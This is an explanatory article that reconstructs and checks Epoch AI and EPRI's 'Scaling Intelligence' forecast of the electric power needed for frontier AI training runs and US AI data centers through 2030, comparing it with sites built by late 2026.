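# "Scaling Intelligence": Epoch AI and EPRI's forecast of the power needed to train frontier AI

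## What the report forecasts and where it starts

*Scaling Intelligence* is a white paper that forecasts the electric power companies will need to train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models through 2030. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that gathers data on the development of AI, prepared it under contract to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's nonprofit research body. Joshua You and David Owen were the principal investigators. Epoch AI and EPRI published the paper on August 11, 2025.

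To train an AI model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a cluster of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model along the way. The paper focuses on frontier models, those that used the most training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) at the time of their release. More compute has so far produced better models, so developers keep building bigger clusters, which need more power.

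EPRI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 needed 100–150 megawatts (MW) each. "Scaling Intelligence" forecasts that a single run will need 1–2 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. All AI in the United States, including training, could need more than 50 GW by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. The low end of the range for a single run continues the past trend, in which power grew 2.2x a year. The high end, 2.9x a year, comes from a calculation that treats growth in compute, hardware efficiency and run duration separately. "Scaling Intelligence" warns that the faster rates are less likely to be achievable.

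### Why utilities care about one site

Planners can use the national total to work out how much generating capacity the country has to add. Behr (2025), in *AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants*, noted that 50 GW would exceed half the capacity of all US nuclear plants. The largest single site is a more local problem, because all of its power has to reach one place. Developers have historically trained each frontier model in one data center, where the chips can exchange updates quickly. Inference, which means answering users' requests with a finished model, doesn't need such a large networked cluster, so companies can spread it across multiple sites.

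In 2025, the cluster that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built in Memphis, Tennessee, already drew 5% of the local utility's peak load. At the top of the forecast, one training run in 2030 would take 16 GW, more than 1% of all US generating capacity. The largest power plant in the country can generate around 7 GW (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), less than half of what that run would need.

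A utility can't treat the load from a training run as temporary. The run ends after some months, but the owner then moves other work onto the chips because they cost too much to leave idle. EPRI has a stake in how companies operate data centers because it leads DCFlex, a project with more than 45 companies that tests whether they can adjust their power demand to help the grid (EPRI, 2025).

### Peak power, energy and overhead

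"Scaling Intelligence" forecasts peak power, the most electricity a data center can draw at one moment. Energy is the draw added up over time, and one can change without the other. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025. The training took 246 million chip-hours on the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of its generation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 102 days to do that. A cluster of 200,000 would need 51 days and use roughly the same energy, but its peak power would be twice as high.

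Training also accounts for only part of AI companies' power use. Epoch AI's summary of the white paper put the split at roughly a third each for training, research experiments and inference. Ostrovsky's overview includes estimates that final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development at each of three developers (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai). A forecast for the largest run is therefore a poor guide to a company's total power demand.

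IT power is the power used by chips, servers and the network between them. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A site with 1 GW of facility power, enough for around a million US homes, therefore has roughly 770 MW for computing. EPRI's forecast is for facility power, so it is directly comparable with a data center's announced capacity only if that figure is also facility power.

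### Two training runs: GPT-4 and Grok 3

Researchers can estimate a training run's power draw from the number and type of chips it used, but developers don't always disclose enough to do this. According to EPRI, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster drawing 22 MW. Training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, drew 150 MW, nearly seven times as much. xAI used about 100,000 H100s at its Colossus data center in Memphis.

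The 150 MW follows from the chip count. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 W. A common server, which holds eight H100s along with ordinary processors, cooling and networking equipment, is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Further overhead in large clusters brings the figure to around 1,500 W per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 150 MW, which matches the capacity of the Memphis site.

That round number for the power to add per chip is not fully settled. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, gives a formula with a smaller allowance, multiplying chip power by 1.82 for the server and then by 1.08 for the facility (the 2025 value). For Grok 4, Epoch AI used larger factors.

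| Calculation | Multiplier on the chip's 700 W | Watts per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, model database | 1.82 × 1.08 | about 1,380 | 138 MW |
| EPRI, white paper | about 2.14 | about 1,500 | 150 MW |
| Epoch AI, Grok 4 estimate | 2.03 × 1.2 | about 1,710 | 171 MW |

The largest of these multipliers is 2.44, which Epoch AI also derived for data centers at peak operation from the specifications of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. If it holds for Colossus too, the computing hardware alone accounts for about 1,420 W per chip, and a total of 1,500 W leaves very little for cooling. But the hardware may draw less power than its specifications suggest. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that an eight-chip H100 server drew at most 8.4 kW under a deliberate stress load, about 18% below its rating.

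I wouldn't make much of the disagreement.

 The gap between 138 and 171 MW amounts to about three months of growth at 2.2x a year.

Epoch AI's database now lists lower figures than the white paper, at 19 MW for GPT-4 and 110 MW for Grok 3. At 1,380 W per chip, 110 MW corresponds to about 80,000 H100s, so the difference for Grok 3 seems to come from a smaller chip count as well as a smaller overhead. The chip count is hard to determine because xAI was expanding the site, Colossus, at the time. According to Epoch AI's record of the largest data centers, Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 by mid-February 2025.

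### From single runs to a trend line

A trend line through the record-setting runs gives an unreliable starting point for the forecast, because there are very few such runs and the records rise in jumps. In Epoch AI's database, GPT-3 set a record of 4.8 MW in May 2020, and no listed run exceeded it until GPT-4 almost three years later. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded GPT-4 in July 2024, at 22 MW, and Grok 3 drew five times as much seven months later. A line from GPT-3 to Grok 3 gives growth of 1.9x a year, while a line from GPT-4 to Grok 3 gives 2.5x. Over five years, those two rates produce results that differ by more than a factor of three.

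For this reason, the white paper runs a regression on a larger group, the running top five. This group includes each model that ranked among the five largest by training compute when it was released, if there is enough data to estimate its power. The group goes back to 2012, but the main chart shows the line only from 2018, and the paper's summary describes the 2.2x as growth since 2018.

A line through the middle of this group describes a typical leading model, whereas the forecast is about the largest one. So the researchers shifted the line upward, using the scatter of the models around it. On a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth is a straight line, the adjusted trend is

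log P(t) = a + b·t + 0.84·s

Here P is peak power, t is time in years, and a and b are the fitted intercept and slope. The last term contains s, the standard deviation of the residuals (the distances between the models and the fitted line). In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the shifted line approximates a run at the 80th percentile of the group. The shift multiplies every value by the same factor, so it does not change the growth rate. The shifted line rises 2.2x a year and reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025.

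That 80 MW is the better starting point for rebuilding the forecast because it fits the published range, although the paper's main text gives the baseline as around 100 MW. Five years of growth from 80 MW gives 4.1 GW at 2.2x a year and 16.4 GW at 2.9x, while the same rates from 100 MW would give 5.2 and 20.5 GW. The arithmetic also implies that "2030" means the start of that year.

This method produces a line that runs below the actual record. When xAI released Grok 3, the trend was at about 89 MW, so Grok 3's 150 MW training run was about eight months ahead of it. Part of the gap may arise because the method shifts the line by only 0.84 standard deviations, while the largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the line passed through Grok 3 instead, the low end of the 2030 forecast would be about 7 GW rather than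 4 GW.

Still, one training run above the trend line is weak evidence that the line is too low. Extending the trend backward at 2.2x a year gives about 2 MW in May 2020, and GPT-3 drew more than twice that, but GPT-4 was almost exactly on the line nearly three years later. Grok 3 could be a similar early jump above the trend. The delay in the data is a stronger reason to suspect that the baseline is low. Developers rarely announce when a run begins, so the published models lag the runs under way by at least several months.

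The choice of models affects the growth rate much less than it affects the starting level. Using the top ten models instead of the top five, and 15 years of data, EPRI reports growth of 2.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.3x. Epoch AI's current table for the top five, based on 29 models, shows growth of 2.2x, with an interval of 1.9x to 2.4x. Even this fairly narrow interval, compounded from 80 MW, gives a range of 2.0 to 6.4 GW by 2030, which the white paper's single baseline does not include.

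## From growth in compute to growth in power

The 2.2x trend comes directly from the power draw of past training runs. The white paper's main projection, the compute-based forecast, takes a longer route. It starts from growth in training compute, then allows for two things that reduce the power a run needs. Hardware efficiency, the computation a cluster delivers per unit of electrical power, rises with each generation of chips. Run duration has also increased, and a longer run can do the same work on a smaller cluster. So:

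growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run duration)

Each term is a yearly multiplier, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. In EPRI's example, compute grows 4x a year, durations grow 1.26x and efficiency grows 1.4x. Power then grows by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x a year, close to the observed 2.2x.

The match is partly luck, because the 1.26x growth in training duration comes from a broad set of notable AI models going back to 2010, whereas the 4x describes frontier models. Among frontier models alone, durations have grown by around 50% a year since 2018, which gives power growth of only 2.0x a year (4.2 / (1.5 × 1.4)). In the broad set, compute has grown 4.6x a year, which gives 2.6x. After five years, growth of 2.6x a year leads to almost four times as much power as growth of 2.0x. EPRI acknowledges that the datasets don't match exactly.

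### Training compute

"Scaling Intelligence" extends the past trend in training compute, which has grown 4.2x a year since 2018 (90% confidence interval 3.6x to 4.9x). Grok 3 fits this trend reasonably well. Its training run took roughly 4×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), about 20 times as many as GPT-4 needed two years earlier.

Cost is the most obvious reason to expect a slowdown. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs has grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Energy makes up only 2–6% of that cost, so higher electricity prices would do little to hold developers back, but the cost of chips might. xAI's Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion, which would become around $550 billion after five years of growth at 2.4x a year. EPRI thinks investment is sufficient for the near term, but that compute can't keep growing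 4x a year indefinitely and that this pace will almost certainly end by the 2030s.

A second worry was that developers might stop building ever larger clusters if good models needed far less compute. V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had matched or beaten Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, and its training run needed only around 3 MW. But better algorithms had already been cutting the compute needed for a given result by about 3x a year for a decade, and total compute kept growing. Such savings can make a bigger run more attractive, because the same money buys a more capable model. EPRI also notes that every large US cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment after DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

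Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, benefit more from extra inference compute than earlier models did, so developers might shift spending away from training. EPRI argues that these models also need training, which works better at larger scale, and that better training makes each unit of inference more useful. This is a good argument for more total training compute but a weaker one for more power at a single site, because training for reasoning may suit clusters spread over several locations.

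More recent estimates of the long-run trend are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. EPRI's 4.2x is near the bottom of that interval.

Growth in a single year can fall below the six-year trend, though. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, a year after the model's release. Growth of 4.2x over that year would have produced a run of about 2×10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor for pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the trend. Developers disclose little, so larger runs may well have gone uncounted.

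Developers' spending suggests that they can still afford rapid growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. AI chips' performance per dollar has also grown about 1.49x a year since 2023, so these budgets could support compute growth of very roughly 6x and 4.5x a year. The budgets cover inference and experiments as well as training.

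The companies can't outgrow the chip industry indefinitely, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. Epoch AI expects the top developers to take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. Epoch AI estimates that shifting more of their compute to training could sustain 5x growth in training compute for another one or two years, even if their overall expansion slows. So 4.2x looks reasonable for the next year or so, but high for the whole period to 2030.

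### Hardware efficiency

EPRI had two estimates of how fast chips become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the faster rate, but it uses only nine widely used AI chips and has a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023) had found 26% a year in a set of 47 chips, with an interval of 23% to 29%. The larger set gives a more precise estimate but includes many chips that no frontier developer would buy today. EPRI used the average of the two rates, 33%, as its lower figure.

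Efficiency has improved at different rates in the newest chips. Nvidia's B200 is about 60% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation AI chip is 67% more efficient than its predecessor, which came out just over a year earlier.

The upper figure also includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training. Developers have trained most recent models with 16-bit numbers, but chips can in theory process the less precise 8-bit numbers about twice as fast for the same power. DeepSeek and Nvidia had already used 8-bit numbers for part of their training. EPRI assumes that the switch doubles efficiency over five years, which multiplies it by 2^(1/5), or 1.15, each year. Multiplying this by 1.33 gives 1.53, though the white paper reports the increase as 52%.

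Developers may not get all of that doubling, because lower precision can make training less effective. The gain also happens only once, so if they complete the switch by 2027, power will grow more slowly until then and faster afterward, even if total growth over the five years is the same.

"Scaling Intelligence" leaves other possible savings out of its calculation. Perfect cooling and power delivery would cut power use by only about 9% at Google and about 20% at less efficient operators. Raising utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical performance that a training run achieves, could save more. Utilization is typically 30–40%, so perfect utilization would cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.5 or more. EPRI found no clear trend in utilization over time and held it constant.

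The efficiency estimate has held up best of the three inputs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year, close to the middle of the 33–52% range. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, or 2.3x and 3.3x a year. The ratio between these rates implies that computation per watt has also risen about 1.4x a year. Because IT power includes the servers and the network, this suggests that the extra equipment around the chips has not cancelled the gains.

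### Run duration

EPRI assumes that training durations will grow by only 10–20% a year, down from the historical 26–50%. By 2025, large runs typically took around 100 days: 90 for Llama 3.1 405B, 90 to 100 for GPT-4 and perhaps 120 for Grok 3. Growth of 15% a year would double that to 200 days by 2030. Companies have good reason not to train for much longer, because their competitors have been releasing new models every couple of months.

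There is also a theoretical ceiling, which comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They consider a developer who has a fixed budget and wants as much computation as possible by a deadline. An early start leaves more time to train, while a late start allows the developer to buy better chips. If chip performance per dollar improves at a continuous rate g, and the run lasts L years, then

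total computation ∝ e^(−gL) × L

The exponential term is the penalty for buying older chips. The total is highest when L = 1/g. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, so their rate of improvement is added to g. With 0.281 for hardware and 0.541 for algorithms, g is 0.822 and L is 1 / 0.822 = 1.22 years, which is the limit of 14–15 months that EPRI cites.

EPRI could have used a lower limit on training time. In July 2025, a month before the white paper came out, Epoch AI updated the calculation with algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware performance per dollar improving 1.35x. The limit fell to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI also found that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

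Neither number is exact. Using the November 2026 rate for chip performance per dollar, 1.49x, lowers the limit to about 8 months. But in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a developer with a growing budget installs new chips during the run. The limit in that case is 10.2 months with their original growth rates. The model is better as an upper bound than as a prediction because it leaves out several reasons to keep runs short. For example, uncertainty about future technology makes long commitments risky, and a cluster bought shortly before the deadline is still useful after the run.

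If training runs stopped getting longer, power would have to grow by 4.2 / 1.42, or about 3x a year, to keep compute on trend. Five years of that growth from 80 MW would give 18 GW, more than the top of the published range.

Training runs can still get longer under a ceiling of 8.6 months. Reaching it from Grok 3's 120 days over five years takes average growth of 17% a year, which is within EPRI's 10–20%. The lower ceiling mostly changes when power demand grows. If durations grow 1.4x a year until May 2027 and then stay flat, power grows about 2.1x a year at first and 3x afterward. Starting from 80 MW, the largest run would need about 0.9 GW at the start of 2028 and 8 GW in 2030. If durations instead grew a steady 15% a year, it would need 1.4 GW and 9 GW. A utility that saw demand running below the forecast in 2027 could easily conclude, wrongly, that it would stay that far below.

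### Combining the rates

EPRI combined the three ranges into one with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each growth rate, applies the formula, and repeats this many times. The values come from log-normal distributions, a standard choice for quantities that multiply together. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The median result is growth of 2.6x a year, with a 10th percentile of 2.2x and a 90th percentile of 2.9x.

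The median is easy to check by hand. The middle of the efficiency range is about 1.42 and the middle of the duration range is about 1.15, so power grows by 4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6x a year.

The spread can be estimated in the same way. If each of the three ranges is a 90% interval, the standard deviations of the logarithms are about 0.094 for compute, 0.041 for efficiency and 0.026 for duration. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.106. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.28 standard deviations from the median, so they are 2.25x and 2.94x, in line with the published figures.

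Compute accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in this reconstruction. The interval for compute, 3.6x to 4.9x, reflects uncertainty in the past trend but not the possibility that the trend will break, so the 2.2–2.9x range is too narrow as a forecast. EPRI calls extending the compute trend to 2030 a simplification for this reason.

The starting point matters about as much as the growth rate. This table adds Grok 3's 150 MW and the median growth rate to the earlier comparison of 80 and 100 MW.

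| Power at start of 2025 | 2030 at 2.2x a year | 2030 at 2.6x a year | 2030 at 2.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16.4 GW |
| 100 MW | 5.2 GW | 11.9 GW | 20.5 GW |
| 150 MW | 7.7 GW | 17.8 GW | 30.8 GW |

The published range for 2030 matches the 80 MW row, but the 2028 forecast is consistent with both 80 and 100 MW, since both give roughly 1–2 GW. Starting from Grok 3 raises the 2030 range to about 8–31 GW. That starting point is defensible because xAI finished pretraining the model in early January 2025.

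Newer inputs give almost exactly the published median for growth in power. If compute grows 5x a year, and efficiency and duration each grow 1.4x, power grows 2.55x a year. Compute has grown faster than EPRI assumed, but so had training durations up to the July 2025 estimate, and the two effects on power roughly cancel. Once runs reached their maximum length, power would have to grow about 3.6x a year to sustain 5x growth in compute.

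### Why there is a second forecast

As EPRI says, the main weakness of the compute-based forecast is that developers may not build that fast. The formula treats the three growth rates as independent, but training compute is the speed of a cluster multiplied by the duration of the run. For compute to keep growing 4.2x a year, cluster speed must grow 2.8x a year if durations grow 50%, and almost 3.7x if they grow 15%. Developers might make that extra effort, or they might accept slower growth in compute.

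Efficiency has a similar problem, because a developer with better chips may train a larger model instead of using less power, especially if the site's power supply is the limit. In defense of the method, EPRI notes that compute growth has stayed stable through many changes in the industry. It may stay near 4x partly because a larger run also needs more training data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare.

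If slower growth in duration does tend to slow compute growth, the simulation gives too much weight to high results. Its highest values combine fast compute growth with durations that barely increase, and that combination should be rare. The chance of exceeding 2.9x is then less than the 10% implied by a 90th percentile, and even the 2.6x is probably somewhat high.

Epoch AI presents the historic baseline as a second forecast because it follows the power of training clusters directly, so it already includes whatever compromises developers have made between chips, time and compute. If power keeps growing 2.2x a year, with efficiency growing 1.42x and run durations 1.15x, compute can grow 3.6x a year. The baseline therefore describes a future in which scaling continues but limits on run duration slow it down. It also happens to coincide with the 10th percentile of the simulation, so two calculations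 support the low end of the published range and only one supports the high end.

So far, developers seem to be building faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading clusters had grown 2.5x a year, with about 1.6x from more chips and 1.6x from better ones. The 3.3x growth in single-site computing capacity since August 2024 is well above that, but below the 3.7x that the middle of EPRI's forecast requires. This growth is only indirect evidence about training, because a site can divide its capacity among many workloads and users, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

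## Checking the forecast against other evidence and against what was built

The historic baseline is based on a small set of training runs whose power use Epoch AI had to estimate. *Scaling Intelligence* therefore checks it against the growth of AI supercomputers and companies' plans for new data centers.

### Supercomputers and announced sites

A dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, meaning any large clusters of AI chips, gives two estimates of how fast power at the leading clusters has grown. Adding up the hardware's power ratings gives 1.95x a year. EPRI also divides the growth in computing performance, 2.5x a year, by an assumed 1.33x a year for chip efficiency, which gives 1.88x. The two estimates would agree if efficiency had grown 1.28x a year (2.5 / 1.95), so efficiency at these clusters seems to have improved slightly more slowly than EPRI assumed.

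Both rates, 1.95x and 1.88x a year, are below the 2.2x at the low end of the forecast. Starting from 80 MW, five years of growth would give 2.3 GW at the higher rate and 1.9 GW at the lower, about half the historic baseline's 4.1 GW. EPRI calls the baseline "roughly consistent" with these trends, which seems generous. It also notes that some of the supercomputers were mainly used for scientific research, so the dataset is a less direct guide to frontier AI.

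In its summary of the same data, Epoch AI projects that the largest AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in 2030, more than twice the historic baseline. The projection is higher because it starts from Colossus after xAI had doubled it to 200,000 chips, twice as many as Grok 3 had used. Colossus then had a capacity of about 300 MW in 2025, and doubling that every year for five years gives 9.6 GW.

Companies' plans support the lower part of the range. EPRI lists sites that would pass 1 GW in 2026 or 2027 and reach 2–5 GW by 2030, and none of the listed plans comes near 16 GW. Meta planned 2 GW by 2030 at Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, with a possible expansion to 5 GW. Anthropic predicted that frontier training would need 5 GW by 2027, spread over several sites, but had no concrete plan to build such a cluster.

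Many plans also fail. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in active use. That is probably too low, because a site that stops short of its planned size still uses some power. On the other hand, a site for 2030 may not have been announced by August 2025, since the large sites that Epoch AI tracked that year took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW.

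### The US total

The national forecast starts from 10 GW of AI power capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. One way to estimate this capacity is from electricity use. Data centers worldwide consumed 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, an average of 47 GW, and the research organization RAND attributed about 15% of that, or 7 GW, to servers capable of AI work. If those servers drew 70% of their capacity on average, their total capacity was 10 GW.

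Epoch AI estimated power from a count of chips. By mid-2024, the Nvidia and Google chips in use had the computing power of about 4 million H100s, which comes to 6 GW at 1,500 W per H100. EPRI extends this to about 9 GW in 2025 by assuming that power doubles every 10 months. But that is the growth rate of computing power, and electric power grows more slowly because chips become more efficient. At 1.64x a year, the rate EPRI uses for power elsewhere, 6 GW would grow to only 7.7 GW by the start of 2025.

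The US share is also a judgment. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45% of all data center energy use, while 75% of the computing power in the supercomputer dataset is there, though the dataset may miss clusters in China. With a 75% share, the US starting point would be 7.5 GW, and every US projection would rise by half.

EPRI extends the 10 GW to 2030 in four ways. The first uses the installed computing power of Nvidia chips, which grows 2.3x a year, or 1.64x in electrical power after allowing for efficiency gains. The second uses chip production, which could grow by up to 70% a year. The other two follow investment by the large cloud companies, which was $371 billion in 2025 and which EPRI estimates could buy about 10 GW of capacity. Because chips improve at similar rates per watt and per dollar, EPRI assumes that a dollar will keep buying about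 the same amount of power capacity.

| Basis for the projection | Yearly growth | Published for 2030, worldwide | Published for 2030, US | Recalculated, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW | 119 GW |
| Chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW | 142 GW |
| Investment, recent growth | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW | 54–163 GW |
| Investment, slower growth | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW | 65 GW |

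Three of the table's rows check out, but the 100 GW estimate based on recent investment growth does not follow from the method described. The calculation in a footnote starts with 10 GW, adds 14 GW in 2025, and increases the yearly addition by 40% through 2029. These additions come to 153 GW, bringing the total to 163 GW. Leaving out the last year gives 109 GW, so the calculation may have stopped a year early. According to the table's explanation, total capacity grows 40% a year, which would give only 54 GW.

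This row could therefore imply anywhere from 27 to 82 GW for the United States. The claim that US demand could exceed 50 GW rests mainly on the two chip-based rows, which both assume buyers will keep paying for rapidly growing numbers of chips.

The national total also provides a check on the forecast for a single run. Grok 3's 150 MW was 3% of the 5 GW in the United States. A 4 GW run would use 8% of a 50 GW total, but a 16 GW run would use about a third. EPRI cites evidence that leading developers use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. If half of the 50 GW went to training, a 16 GW run would use almost two-thirds of the training power. But EPRI expects several large runs to compete at any given time, each using up to 5 GW. A run at the top of the forecast range would therefore require either a much larger national total or an industry in which one developer dominates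 training.

### Newer estimates of the total

In February 2026, EPRI published scenarios that count construction projects instead of extending growth rates. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), data centers of all kinds will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. The scenarios differ in how many projects are operating by then:

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity |
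|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

These figures are about 60% higher than the projections EPRI made in 2024, mainly because developers announced and started so many projects in the following 18 months. *Powering Intelligence* translates the scenarios into 56–132 GW of IT capacity in 2030, compared with 35–44 GW in 2024. These capacity figures include ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mining, so they aren't directly comparable with the white paper's total for AI.

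The white paper's 50 GW of facility power for AI corresponds to roughly 38 GW of IT power. EPRI attributes 15–25% of data centers' electricity use to AI, which leaves around 30 GW of IT capacity for everything else. If the rest of the industry stayed the same size, the total would be about 68 GW, which is well inside the new range and nearer its low end. EPRI's estimate of AI's share also supports the white paper's starting point. US data centers used 177–192 TWh in 2024, so a 15–25% share implies 4–8 GW of capacity for AI if servers draw 70% of capacity.

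Epoch AI's own estimate has risen since the white paper. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continued, twice the white paper's headline figure. For comparison, all of US industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025. Demand would have to grow 82% a year to go from 5 GW to 100 GW in five years, faster than in any of the white paper's four projections.

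Construction so far has also outpaced the chip-based projections. In late November 2026, Epoch AI counted 20.4 GW of facility power at the 99 AI data centers it tracks. It estimates in its methodology that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). If the remaining sites use as much power per unit of computing capacity, the world total is about 44 GW (range 26 to 68 GW). Growth of 64–70% a year from 10 GW would have produced only 26–28 GW by then. The 44 GW estimate is crude, but the white paper's chip-based figures look low for 2026.

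### The largest sites in December 2026

The power of single sites has grown at close to the rate that the white paper forecast for single training runs. A September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one site grew 2.3x a year. In August 2024, a Google site in Nebraska held the record with 237 MW. Colossus held it next, followed by New Carlisle, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, which reached 910 MW in March 2026. Colossus 2, a second Memphis site owned by xAI (now called SpaceXAI), took the record in June with 946 MW.

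Colossus 2 has since grown again, and Epoch AI's latest estimates, from late November, put it at 1,246 MW. Extending the September trend to that date gives about 1,380 MW, so the record is roughly 10% below the trend.

To compare these sites with EPRI's forecast, their IT power has to be converted to facility power. Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for the large cloud companies and by 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information about a site. With those default factors, the five largest sites are:

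| Site | Main users | IT power | Approximate facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,150 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 810 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 760 MW |

Most of these figures come from satellite images of cooling equipment, along with permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is 890 to 1,740 MW of IT power. The ranking of the top sites is therefore uncertain, but at least one site has very probably passed 1 GW of facility power.

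The plans in the white paper have held up fairly well. Stargate Abilene, in Texas, was due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026 and has roughly done so. Meta had planned for Hyperion to reach 1.5 GW by the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects it to open at the start of 2028 with 1,676 MW of IT power, or about 2 GW in total.

Shorter-range predictions were too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. New Carlisle was due to reach 1 GW in January and did so by late March, while Colossus 2 was due in February and reached it by June. Abilene had passed 1 GW by early November. Using the default factors, the Meta and Microsoft sites were still below 1 GW in late November. Delays of a few months are within the error of the dates, but in a forecast where power more than doubles each year, four months of growth multiplies it by about 1.3.

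The growth rate of the record supports the forecast but doesn't show which of the two projections is better. Its 90% interval runs from 1.9x to 2.7x a year, which includes both the baseline's 2.2x and the compute-based forecast's 2.6x. The trend is also based on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and power figures to reflect their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 1.5x to 2.9x a year.

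### From a site's capacity to a run's power

The forecast's power level is harder to check than its growth rate. The forecast implies that the largest training run will draw 390–670 MW at the start of 2027 (80 MW at the start of 2025, growing 2.2 to 2.9 times a year). Colossus 2 has about 1,740 MW, 2.6 to 4.5 times as much. But the largest site already had about 3.6 times the white paper's trend-line figure of 80 MW at the start of 2025, so this gap does not show that the forecast was too low.

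A training run rarely uses the whole of a record-sized site. Three companies use Colossus 2, and each may divide its share among training, experiments and inference. The details are often secret, and Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center or how much of it they use. Companies may also build more than their next run requires, to keep the option of a larger one. EPRI gives the example of the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon could use for smaller models or inference if a single huge run proved unnecessary.

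Capacity also overstates average power use, which Epoch AI says is typically 60–80% of capacity at these data centers because of idle time and maintenance. This matters less for a forecast of peak power, but a utility's meter readings will look lower than the figures in the table.

xAI's first Colossus site once held the largest known training run and is now rented to another developer. When xAI trained Grok 3 there, the run took up essentially the whole site, which was then smaller than Google's record-holding site in Nebraska. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user.

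A run can also be larger than any one site. Google trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described training clusters that span several campuses as uncommon. If they become common, the largest run could exceed the largest site, and the site record would no longer be a useful upper limit.

Today's largest sites could easily accommodate a training run in the forecast range, which would take 22–38% of the power of Colossus 2 or 31–54% of New Carlisle's. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1,475,000 H100s, so such a run there would use the equivalent of about 330,000 to 570,000 H100s. Grok 3 used 100,000. A run that took a third of either site would draw 410 MW at New Carlisle or 580 MW at Colossus 2, both within the forecast range.

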